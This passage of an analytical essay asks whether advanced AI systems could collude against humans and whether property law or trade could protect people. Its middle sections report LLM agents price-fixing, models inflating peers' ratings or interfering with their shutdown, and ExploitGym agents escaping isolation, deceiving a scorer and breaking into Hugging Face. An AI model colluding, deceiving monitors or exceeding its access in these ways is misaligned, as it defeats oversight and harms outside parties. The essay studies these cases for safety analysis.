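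Suppose machine A submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise cheats. If machine B submits the same program, both cooperate and get 3 points. If B submits anything else, A's program cheats, and B gets at most 1 point. B therefore does best by submitting the same program, and so does A. Neither has to care about the future or be good at detecting cheats, because each program checks the other's text before acting.

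Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any result that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent, which here is 1 point. For example, A's program could cheat half the time while B's always cooperated, and each would switch to cheating if the other's text differed from the agreed version. A would average 4 points and B 1.5, which is still more than the 1 point at most that B could get by refusing. A pact among machines could therefore be stable but very unequal.

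A test for identical text is fragile, since a single extra space would make it fail. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and three others, replaces it with a test of behaviour. The paper's program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and cheats otherwise. No such proof exists for a program that always cheats, so FairBot never cooperates with it.

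Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious because each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if a proof of this statement exists, the statement is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it existed, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

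The same paper describes a shrewder program, PrudentBot. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would cheat a program that always cheats. Playing against four kinds of opponent, the two programs score as follows:

| Opponent | FairBot's points | PrudentBot's points |
|---|---|---|
| Always cheats | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 |
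| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does better than FairBot only by exploiting a program that cooperates unconditionally. A person who can't read a machine's code can't make their own choice depend on it, so to the machine they look like one of the first two opponents in the table, and PrudentBot defects against both. People would then be safe only with machines that, like FairBot, accept 3 points when they could take 5, or that care about people for some other reason.

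These results assume unlimited time to search for proofs, but a rougher method also works. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2019) describes a program that cooperates outright in a small share of games, say one in a hundred. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the simulated opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one level of the simulation happens to cooperate outright and every level above copies that choice. An opponent that always cheats gets 5 points in one game out of a hundred and 1 point in the rest, or 1.04 on average, which is less than it would get by cooperating.

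### The same ability can protect people

Under these results, a machine that can prove another will keep a secret agreement against humans can also prove that another will keep a rule protecting them. Moravec's robot companies would gain from this, because a company that could read its neighbours' police clauses would know in advance that they would help against an outlaw. Both kinds of pact can be stable, so whom a pact benefits depends on which programs the machines start with.

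Suppose some machines are guardians, which trade only with machines they can prove would act against anyone who harms people. The rest are accomplices, which trade only with machines they can prove would ignore the harm. Two machines that trade get 3 points each, and two that don't get 1 each. When two accomplices trade, they also take something from people, which gives each of them 2 more points. If machines meet at random and a share *g* of them are guardians, a guardian averages 1 + 2*g* points and an accomplice 1 + 4(1 − *g*). Guardians do better only when *g* is greater than two thirds.

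If machines can rewrite themselves, they will tend to copy whichever type does better, so a world that starts with 80 per cent guardians would move towards having only guardians, while one that starts with 60 per cent would move towards having none. The threshold between these outcomes also depends on how much there is to take from people. If accomplices gained nothing extra, guardians would need only a bare majority. Guardians could reduce the accomplices' gain by stopping thefts as well as refusing to trade.

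Yudkowsky's argument shows that superintelligent machines could form a pact against humans without relying on promises, law or reputation, but not that they would. His prediction that they would also depends on the premise that hardly any of them will care about people. Someone who expects most machines to be guardians can accept his point about code and reach the opposite conclusion.

James Miller has suggested that self-interest might also make a coalition hesitate. He imagines people agreeing to kill everyone over eighty and divide up their property. They might promise to do it only once, but nobody could rely on the promise, and each member would have to fear being in the next group killed. A coalition of machines that eliminated outsiders would create the same fear among its own members. But Miller adds that machines might be able to remove this fear by modifying their own code to rule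 out a second purge.

### Drexler's reply

Eric Drexler, the engineer whose nanotechnology shields Joy had criticised, has given the most developed answer to the objection. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each doing a limited task, rather than the single mind with its own goals that people often picture. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), he argued that people could use very capable systems they did not trust, even for work on AI safety, provided they arranged the systems so that collusion would fail. A later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, restates the argument.

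Drexler's main claim is that collusion gets harder as the systems become more numerous, more different and more opposed in their tasks. One group might propose designs, another look for faults in them and a third test the results. If people train the groups separately, give them different information and limit their contact, any group that wants to collude has to guess whether the rest will go along, and a single honest critic could expose the plan.

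A conspiracy among machines becomes harder to keep secret as it grows, when the systems decide independently. If each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing to join and reporting it, a conspiracy of twenty stays secret about 82 per cent of the time, and a conspiracy of five hundred less than 1 per cent of the time. If all five hundred are copies of one system and react alike, the chance of secrecy remains 99 per cent. Having many machines therefore protects against conspiracy only if they differ from one another.

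Yudkowsky replied to Drexler's 2022 essay that it was hubris to suppose people could prevent far cleverer entities from finding an agreement that suited them all. The machines might not even need to exchange messages, since each could estimate how likely the others were to cooperate, and join in if the likelihood was high enough. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something close to a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities.

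Yudkowsky accepted that people might keep weaker systems from cooperating with each other. But he said stronger systems would follow within months, so the weaker ones would first have to do something that made the world safe from the stronger ones. Drexler thought the weaker systems could do this by designing and testing defences. Because the defenders would move first and could gather far more resources, he argued, a stronger system that came later could do little, whatever it planned. His argument depends on defence not taking too many resources, which is most doubtful in biology.

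Their dispute also leaves open how coexistence could work without human control. Drexler's way of using machines safely depends on people having the power to choose the systems, divide the tasks and limit the communication. If the machines ran their own affairs, they would decide how alike to be and whom to talk to, and they could remove each of the obstacles he describes.

### Paying machines to break ranks

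Brin's proposal in WIRED to reward informers might still work without human managers, since rival machines could go on exposing one another. The reward can also be much smaller than the damage it prevents. Suppose people hold half the world's resources and ten equally strong machines hold 5 per cent each. If all ten join a pact against humans and it succeeds, each ends up with 10 per cent. A machine that values resources linearly would therefore inform for a reward of slightly more than 5 per cent, a tenth of what people would lose. If it thinks the pact has a 60 per cent chance of success and expects to lose everything otherwise, joining is worth 6 per cent to it, against the 5 per cent it already holds, so a reward of slightly more than 1 per cent is enough.

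Human authorities use the same method against cartels. Since 1993, the US Department of Justice has promised immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation begins. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) examines which of these methods could work for AI agents.

A cartel member confesses because it trusts the department to keep its word. A machine that betrayed nine others would need to trust that someone could both reward it and protect it from the others. If the pact had a good chance of success, the people promising the reward might soon be unable to deliver it. The offer would also have to reach the machine before it joined the pact, because a machine that had rewritten itself to be incapable of informing could no longer accept. And if machines can reach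 an understanding without messages, as Yudkowsky suggests, an informer would have little evidence to show.

### Code that nobody can verify

The programs game theorists study are a few lines long, but a modern AI system is mostly a neural network, billions of numbers adjusted in training. A rival with a complete copy could run it and watch what it does, but nobody yet knows how to prove what it will do in a new situation. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* pointed out that no general method can decide what an arbitrary program will do, but that a program may still have some simpler, checkable feature that guarantees the behaviour in question.

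Others in the same discussion disagreed about whether machines would have this ability. One thought AI civilisation would dominate humanity because AIs could read each other's source code "and thus trust much more deeply". Another answered that machine learning does not normally produce systems that can share their mental states, and that connecting them would probably take a lot of effort.

A machine that had read another's code would still have to establish that this was the code actually running and that the other machine had no hidden copies with different orders. Two machines that distrusted each other might never be sure of either. Later machines could solve part of the problem by designing themselves so that others could check them, and they would have good reason to, since a machine that can prove its honesty is a better trading partner.

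If machines can't verify one another's code, they will find it harder to form a pact against people, but honest machines will also find it harder to run a police force that works by reading its members' memories. Both become easier if machines can verify code. Drexler's followers therefore cannot assume that machines are unreadable when discussing conspiracies and readable when discussing policing.

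Copies are an exception, because two instances of one model know a good deal about each other without proof and come close to passing Tennenholtz's test of identical text. This makes diversity of design more important than the number of machines. Researchers at King's College London argue that perfect alignment between AI and humans is mathematically impossible, and they recommend a varied ecosystem of AI systems that balance and correct one another (*Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, 2026). Developers currently have strong reasons to run many copies of one model instead, because training a large model costs a great deal and running another thousand copies is comparatively cheap. It is not known how different the systems would need to be. The Cooperative AI Foundation would like to fund research on how agents' similarity, number and forms of communication affect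 collusion.

The machines' aims would also have to be diverse. If two machines wanted exactly opposite things, no pact could benefit both, and each would have reason to expose the other. But exactly opposite aims are rare. A machine that wants to make staples and one that wants to make paperclips are rivals, yet both can still do better by sharing. Machines that want different things may find it easier to agree than machines that want the same thing, since one could take the metals and another the sunlight.

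Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter from a book on cooperation among different kinds of minds, draws on the US Constitution, which set institutions against one another so that none could become a tyranny. It argues that if every agent is a small player among others with different goals, each has an interest in keeping the framework that lets it use the others' work. But it concedes that much of civilisation's stability comes from limits on how well humans can fake their motives, and that agents with an unlimited ability to fake would be "frightening". It describes an experiment in which one model hid bad news about a company inside an innocent-looking answer and another model understood the hidden message.

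### Cartels in simulated markets

Members of a cartel police one another by watching each other's prices and punishing anyone who undercuts them, and customers outside the cartel pay higher prices as a result. Economists have tested whether language models form cartels without being told to.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer let pairs of agents running on GPT-4 set prices for competing products over hundreds of rounds. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but each saw the other's past prices. They settled on prices well above the competitive level. Adding a reminder to the instructions that a lower price usually sells more brought prices down, though they stayed above the competitive level. The agents' written plans suggested that fear of a price war helped to keep prices up.

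Newer models have made explicit agreements. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in simulated businesses, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited rival models into fixing prices after being told to make as much money as it could from a vending business. Fixing prices is far less serious than agreeing to dispossess humanity, but these experiments show that agents given selfish goals can find a shared interest against outsiders without being told to look for one.

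In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues gave models tasks in which honest work would lead to another model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to protect the other one, but some gave it better marks than it deserved or interfered with the shutdown. The situations were artificial, and the models may have been acting out a familiar story about machines siding with one another. Their motive matters little if models are used to monitor one another, because a false report is still false.

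Models sometimes report wrongdoing by people. In tests described in Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, the model had computer tools and instructions to act boldly. When it found evidence of serious crimes by its users, it sometimes wrote to the authorities or the press.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case so far of machines cooperating against the rules happened in July 2026, when agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

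OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken in the specified way. Agents stuck on these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week.

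Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden codes, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read the records of their work and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them joined projects to deceive the scorer. When one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, others hoped to use data stored there to learn how the scorer worked, and about 700 took part in the attack. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase joined in.

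Hardly any of the agents objected to the attack. Wijk and colleagues found one that judged the activity malicious and took no part. Another refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. A third asked the group for permission to email a real researcher about some data, then dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a person. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but they usually continued.

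None of the agents reported the attack to a human. A search of their records found that only three to six considered reporting misconduct outside the group. Some decided it wasn't their job. Others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. A few raised the alarm on the message board, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 per cent chance of telling a human, the chance that all would stay silent would have been about six in a million. But the agents were far from independent. About 95 per cent of those in the attack were copies of one research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how a diverse society of machines would behave, but it shows that having many machines adds little safety when they are copies.

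The agents did police one another on behalf of the group. They claimed ownership of tasks, ordered one another to hold off and issued vetoes. After some agents posted under others' names, at least 19 adopted digital signatures to prove who was posting, and sent 429 signed messages. Brin wants machines to have verified identities so that they can hold one another to account, but these agents invented a simple version of verified identity to coordinate a break-in more reliably.

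Some agents also risked or ended their own runs in experiments that could help only others, sometimes under pressure from agents assigned to recruit them. This complicates the arguments of Drexler and Brin, which mostly concern selfish machines that will betray the others when they gain by it. Rewards for informing might have to outweigh a habit of helping as well as any calculated gain from cooperating. But that habit may not have been the main motive for the attack. An automated analysis of a sample of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, while 21 mentioned helping others or returning favours.

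The investigators had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing without question. They noticed no case of deliberate lying, but could not rule out that the model had misled them. A model that readily adopts another agent's point of view can be a poor reviewer even if the two are not colluding.

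One incident under test conditions can show that such cooperation is possible, but not how often it would happen. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for the test, and the tasks were about breaking into software. One OpenAI researcher said that agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, so requests on the board may have looked like legitimate instructions. No agent was assigned to watch the others or offered anything for reporting them, so the incident does not test Brin's proposal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. These cases make it unlikely that the July agents' behavior was a one-off, but they don't show how common it is.

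The agents also did not conspire to overthrow anyone. Those that tampered with records were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people. The attack faded after most of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

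## Whether the machines' rules would protect humans

If the machines contained their rogues, resisted any would-be ruler and kept their agreements with one another, they would have a working legal order, but it might exclude humans. The Scottish philosopher David Hume considered a similar case in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), with humans as the strong party.

### Hume's creatures too weak to resist

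Hume imagined a species that lived among us and could reason, but was so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us suffer for provoking it. He thought the "laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing, because they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

This followed from his account of justice, in which people keep rules about property because the rules are useful, and the rules lapse when they stop being useful. After a shipwreck, nobody calls it a crime for survivors to grab whatever will keep them alive. In the poets' golden age, when the rivers flowed with wine and milk, nobody needed to distinguish mine from yours. Between very unequal parties, the rules are useless to the strong side, which can break them without inconvenience.

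Hume thought humans were plainly in this position towards animals. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine themselves in the same position, and that they had thrown off the restraints of justice and "even of humanity" in how they treated the Indians. So in one of his own examples, the stronger side abandoned gentleness, the only protection his account gave the weak.

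Hume's other example was more hopeful. He wrote that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, and that men acting together were always strong enough to keep them there, but that women commonly broke up this alliance by winning over individual men. Humans might break up an alliance of machines in the same way if some machines cared about them or depended on them. Hume also observed that people extend justice to outsiders as they find it useful to deal with them, first from the family to the society and then to other societies that trade with it.

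Humans among superior machines could therefore hope for kindness, allies or useful trade. The strong might also need property rules among themselves and be unable to exclude the weak without undermining those rules, a possibility Hume did not consider in this passage.

### Law that the machines need for themselves

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) wrote that humans should rely on law more than on the machines' values. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would like to live with, most wanted them weak, stupid and easy to kill. Most of the experts at a workshop wanted robots with the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed what mattered most. People choosing a country to retire to, he argued, want low prices, company they like and little risk of being robbed, and they do not consult surveys of the inhabitants' values.

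Hanson argued that once robots were vastly more capable than people, humans would be like retired people, with few skills to sell. If the robots kept the peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves, humans could live comfortably off their property in an immensely rich world. In making this argument, he did not explain why the robots would apply the same law to humans.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a blog post replying to Hanson, objected that he had aimed too low. It compared the benefit of trading with the world economy to that of having an economy whose main purpose was to please you. The second is obviously better if someone knows how to build it. Hanson's proposal is more useful as insurance, since it might still protect people from machines that care nothing for them.

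Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), gives the reason Hanson left out. If machines violently took what humans own, every machine would have to wonder whether it would be next. They would invest less, and even those that kept their property would find less to buy. Assadi's example is the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, which nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and abolished private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon retreated from the policy.

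Assadi also asks why the rest of the United States does not seize Alaska, whose non-federal property he values at roughly a trillion dollars. The other forty-nine states could change the Constitution and would easily win a war. He accepts that affection for Alaskans is part of the reason, but thinks the main one is that the seizure would make every American's property less safe. If he is right, humans could be safe even if nobody wanted their labour and they could not fight back.

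Suppose equally wealthy machines could rob humans and split the proceeds equally, but doing so would give each machine a chance *x* of later losing everything to the others. If the machines value wealth linearly, the robbery pays only if *x* is smaller than the share of the world's wealth that humans own. For example, if humans own 10 per cent and ten machines own 9 per cent each, the robbery would raise each machine's share to 10 per cent. Allowing for the risk, its expected share would be 10 × (1 − *x*) per cent, which is more than 9 per cent only if *x* is below 10 per cent.

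The less humans own, then, the smaller the chance of being robbed in turn needed to deter machines from robbing them. If humans held a thousandth of the world's wealth, a one-in-a-thousand chance would be enough. The protection is weakest at the beginning, when humans still own nearly everything. If machines held 10 per cent between them, robbing humans could make each of them ten times richer, and only a chance above 90 per cent of losing it all would deter them. Assadi would let machines own property because those that own nothing have no property to lose.

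This calculation leaves out the losses from fighting and the investment that a robbery would discourage, and including them would favour humans. It also assumes that robbing humans would frighten the machines at all.

### Where the machines could draw the line

If every machine were certain that the robbery would stop at humans, *x* would be zero, and humans would be unprotected however little they owned. The machines would still have property law, but it would no longer cover humans. Assadi considers three other lines the machines might draw to decide who is protected.

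In the first case, only a single superintelligent machine has property. It could take everything, because there would be no other machines to alarm. Assadi thinks this would require very fast self-improvement, with the number of chips fixed and the machines producing all their own training data. He gives it a 5 to 10 per cent chance, though he calls the estimates behind such forecasts extremely noisy.

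Machines might also limit property law to those that are superhumanly good at making agreements. If these machines could trust one another completely, they would not need the reassurance that property law provides. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties have secrets and find it hard to bind their future selves. Two machines could jointly build a third to enforce their treaty, but one of them might hide a back door in it. He also argues that greater skill alone doesn't lead to robbery, since Amazon is far better organised than an ice cream seller on a beach, whose property is still safe. But Amazon and the seller both live under a government stronger than either, and the question is what happens once humans no longer run it.

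Assadi doubts that the natural dividing line would be between machines and humans, though it would be the simplest. He expects a variety of AIs to develop gradually inside organisations that also include people, so rival coalitions would mostly contain both. He thinks denying AIs all rights would make the division between machines and humans much sharper. He notes that slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing of free people. After Haiti won its independence, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the massacre of the French who remained there.

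Henry VIII's seizure of monastic land is a troubling example of how property rules can stop protecting one group while still protecting others. Between 1536 and 1540 he closed about eight hundred religious houses in England and Wales and took their land. Lay landowners did not conclude that he would take their land next, and many of them bought the monasteries' land from him. When his daughter Mary brought the country back to the Catholic Church in the 1550s, the buyers kept their purchases, and the Pope's representative had to accept this. The seizure had given the most powerful people in the country a reason to defend the new boundary between owners who were protected and owners who were not.

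When Henry VIII seized the monasteries' property, everyone in England could tell a monastery from a manor, so other landowners were not at risk of being treated as monasteries. The line between humans and machines would be about as clear, at least while few people were partly machine. Separating their property would be harder if ownership were thoroughly mixed. A machine that leases its land from a human landlord, or has human shareholders and human debtors, would lose some of its own contracts if human titles became void. But Henry's government created a special court to manage the monasteries' property and settle claims on it, and machines would do that work faster. Mixed ownership would make seizing humans' property more harmful to machines, but it would not rule it out.

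Assadi also argues that conquerors have taken less than people suppose. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule until 1948, and neither the Mongols nor the Spanish seized everything. He thinks Andrew Jackson's government also hurt American interests when it drove the Cherokees from land that treaties had promised them, since other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers. He concedes that taking everything may have benefited the conquerors in one case, Tasmania, where British colonists killed much of the Aboriginal population in a short war and exiled most of the survivors to a small island. He blames this on the lack of any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with.

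That explanation is doubtful. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that the survivors agreed to leave in return for promises that the colonial government then broke. If so, the two sides could negotiate, but the weaker side could not make the stronger side keep its promises. Conquerors usually leave the conquered something, but people could keep most of their property and still die if they lost their farmland or a breathable atmosphere.

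### Rights as a peace settlement

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from an earlier stage, when humans and AI systems can still seriously hurt each other. They argue that current law pushes both sides towards war. An AI system is the property of a company, which has every reason to switch it off or reprogram it if its goals differ from the company's. A capable system therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to act before it does.

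In the model, each side gets 3,000 if they ignore each other and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs a right not to be shut down would be an unreliable way to prevent conflict, because it only moves value from people to AIs. In their model, the AIs attack unless they receive more than 1,000, and people prefer their old strategy unless they keep more than 3,000, so there has to be more than 4,000 to divide. The right can work with 5,000 available, but if a lone attacker would get only 3,999, no division satisfies both sides. Since people would lose value by granting the right, the AIs would also expect them to withdraw it as soon as it suited them.

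The two authors would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract never to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to hear the case. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as a new vaccine in return for some computing time. In the model, each such bargain is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 bargains, each side's total gain passes 5,000, and trading is worth more than attacking.

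This sum counts a distant bargain as much as today's. Salib and Goldstein write that a preference for earlier gains would generally just mean more bargains, but it can also keep the total from ever reaching 5,000. If each bargain is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, even an endless series adds up to no more than 3/(1 − *d*), which reaches 5,000 only when *d* is at least 0.9994. Parties that trade every day would meet this threshold if they valued a bargain a year away at about 80 per cent of one today, which seems reasonable, but parties that trade once a year would have to value it at 99.94 per cent. The settlement therefore needs frequent trade or very patient machines.

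Peace also depends on trust. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack does better to attack first, so both peace and war are stable. They hope that granting machines rights would signal that people mean to keep the peace.

Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade has this effect among humans. Indian towns where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with one another have had less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. Most studies of countries also find that those that trade more with each other fight fewer wars, though Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers when they went to war in 1914. The economist Saumitra Jha traced the lower violence in Indian towns to medieval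 ports, where Muslim merchants offered links to overseas markets that Hindus could neither copy nor seize. It is much less clear what people could offer machines that would be as hard to copy or seize.

### Whether people would have anything to sell

Salib and Goldstein say that their settlement fails in the long run unless human labour stays valuable to AIs. They accept that AIs will probably become better than people at every task that AIs care about, but they think trade could continue because of comparative advantage.

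They give the example of a tax lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work. An accountant, Betty, needs an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her, although Alice is better at both jobs. In the same way, an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers, because any computing it used to steer repair robots would be unavailable for finding primes.

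This works only if people do not use up whatever the AI is short of. An AI can easily be copied, so it would not be short of time as Alice is, but it might be short of chips or energy. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. An AI short of energy would do better to maintain the computers itself, seize the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would solve an energy shortage, perhaps with fusion power, and go back to being short of chips.

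They add, like Moravec, that fighting is wasteful, so both sides should prefer some peaceful division. People could give machines more reason to keep the peace with a device that would wreck the production of advanced chips if machines attacked, which would hurt the machines much more than people. Hume's creatures had no such way to make the strong regret an injury.

Neither argument holds for a machine that could win easily and had no use for human work, and Salib and Goldstein write of that case, "We are dead either way." To keep AIs from reaching that point, they would deny AIs the rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their workings private. Human courts and regulators would have to enforce these limits, so the proposal is a way of sharing the world with machines that people can still restrain. Assadi's argument covers the period when people no longer can, since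 it depends on machines' fears about one another and works even when human labour is worthless.

### Ants and sunlight

People who doubt that machines would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace replied that this is mainly because we can't talk to them. She argued that ants could do many useful jobs for us, such as cleaning inside narrow pipes, if we could tell them what we wanted and what we would give them in return. AIs can talk to us, so the comparison with ants gives no reason to expect that they would refuse to trade.

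Grace's point removes one objection, but being able to talk to someone also makes it possible to threaten them. Leopold's agents in the Congo could communicate with the local people, who alone knew how to gather the rubber the agents wanted. The agents held hostages until villagers delivered it. If we could talk to ants, we might offer them sugar to clean the pipes, or threaten to destroy their nest if they refused. Our choice would depend on the effort and resources each took and on whether anyone would stop us.

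In *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argued against the related hope that machines with the whole solar system at their disposal would leave the Earth alone. The Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's wealth, then about $170 billion, comes to about $77, but a stranger who asked him for it would probably not get it. Yudkowsky concluded that a machine that could use all the sunlight would want the Earth's share too.

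Yudkowsky also rejected the appeal to comparative advantage. The theory shows that two parties gain more from trading than from leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger one gains more from trading than from killing the other and using its land. Trade would save the Earth only if what people produced with its sunlight were worth more to the machines than anything the machines could do with the same light, and he thought it would be worth much less.

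This argument is hard to answer as a point about trade, but it is weaker against Assadi's argument, which compares the gain from robbery with the danger of encouraging it. If humans held only the Earth's sunlight, a machine would do better to leave them alone even if it thought robbing them added only a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. But this protection also vanishes if the machines are sure that robbing humans would not lead to machines being robbed.

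Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the proofs about programs that cooperate, has argued that a very small amount of kindness could also be enough. A machine that gave even a tiny weight to the wishes of creatures that already existed would spare the Earth, because it would lose almost nothing by doing so. One difficulty is timing. Until machines had built an industry in space, most of their resources would be the Earth's metals, factories and power. Leaving people alone during those years would require a large sacrifice, and a machine racing its rivals might conclude that it could not make one.

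### Wages and rent

Moravec saw a danger in honest trade as well. He wrote in *Robot*, in a passage that Joy quoted with alarm, that South America was once an island continent with pouched versions of rats, deer and tigers. When a land bridge joined it to North America, the northern mammals wiped out almost all of them within a few thousand years. Moravec thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". People unable to afford necessities would be "squeezed out of existence".

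The animal history is now doubtful. Palaeontologists think the large pouched predators had mostly died out before their northern counterparts arrived, and opossums later spread north as far as Canada. The economic argument does not depend on this history.

Suppose a person works for machines and earns 2 units a day, and the land that grows their food rents for 1. Then the machines find a use for such land that is worth 5 a day, and they bid against one another until the rent reaches 5. The person still earns 2, so they can no longer afford to eat.

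Trade between them is still worthwhile. If a day of human labour saves a machine computing worth 3, the machine gains 1 by paying a wage of 2, and the person would rather have 2 than nothing. Comparative advantage guarantees that such a bargain is possible, but not that the wage is enough to live on. Even if the machine paid the full 3, the person would still be 2 short of a living wage.

Suppose a neighbour with the same skills owns the plot they live on. The neighbour grows food on it, pays no rent and earns the same 2 a day. If the neighbour also owns a second plot, it brings in 5 more, and the machines' discovery has made them rich. The two people differ only in that one owns land.

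Something similar happened in the Scottish Highlands, where from the later eighteenth century landlords evicted thousands of tenant families because sheep farmers would pay more for the land. Most tenants had no title that a court would recognise, so landlords could lawfully evict them. Many families moved to the coast, to the cities or across the Atlantic, but people priced off the Earth's farmland would have nowhere comparable to go.

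Machines would have good uses for farmland. About a tenth of a hectare can feed one person on a diet of mostly plants. Covered with solar panels, the same land would supply roughly 10 kilowatts on average, enough to run about a dozen of the chips that large AI models use. Machines would probably cover the deserts first, where the sunlight is stronger and the land cheaper, so farm rents might stay low for a long time. If machines also learned to grow the same food on a fifth of the land, the person in the example would again pay 1 a day. People without property would need food to keep getting cheaper faster than land gets more expensive, and no one knows whether it would.

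Landowners need not hope for this, but their safety depends on someone enforcing their titles. The machines could gain 5 every day by taking the neighbour's plot. Human police and courts can prevent this while they are strong enough. After succession only other machines could, so the neighbour would be relying on the fears that Assadi describes, or on machines that cared about people for some other reason. Since most people own little land, even perfect enforcement would protect only some of them, unless everyone first received a share of the machines' income, as in Moravec's tax-funded retirement.

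### Losing influence without a breach of the law

In the dangers described so far, someone robs people or the market prices them out. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could gradually lose nearly all influence over the future even if no machine ever broke the law or set out to take power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, companies and culture serve human needs partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions depend on people. A company needs workers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out its orders. Rulers who treat these people too badly face strikes, desertion and falling revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the protection people enjoy comes from this dependence and would fade as AI took over the work.

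Humans could lose their influence without anyone intending it. A company that kept its human managers might lose customers to one that replaced them with AI. A government could collect most of its revenue from automated companies, which would give it more reason to listen to them than to its citizens. AI systems could produce most of the news, entertainment and companionship, and so shape what people thought normal. These changes would reinforce one another. Wealthy automated companies could lobby for laws that suited them, and a public that relied on machine-made news might see little reason to object. People might no longer be able to reverse the process by the time they wanted to.

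The law could ruin the landowner in the earlier example without seizing the land. Suppose a legislature taxed all land at 60 per cent of its rent, whoever owned it. The owner would owe 3 a day but earn only 2, and would have to sell. A machine using the same land would make 5, owe the same 3 and keep 2. Economists have often recommended taxing land because owners cannot respond by producing less of it. Such a tax would not frighten investors as a seizure would, so machines would have little reason to fear the precedent. Mutual policing would not help either, since no machine would have broken a rule.

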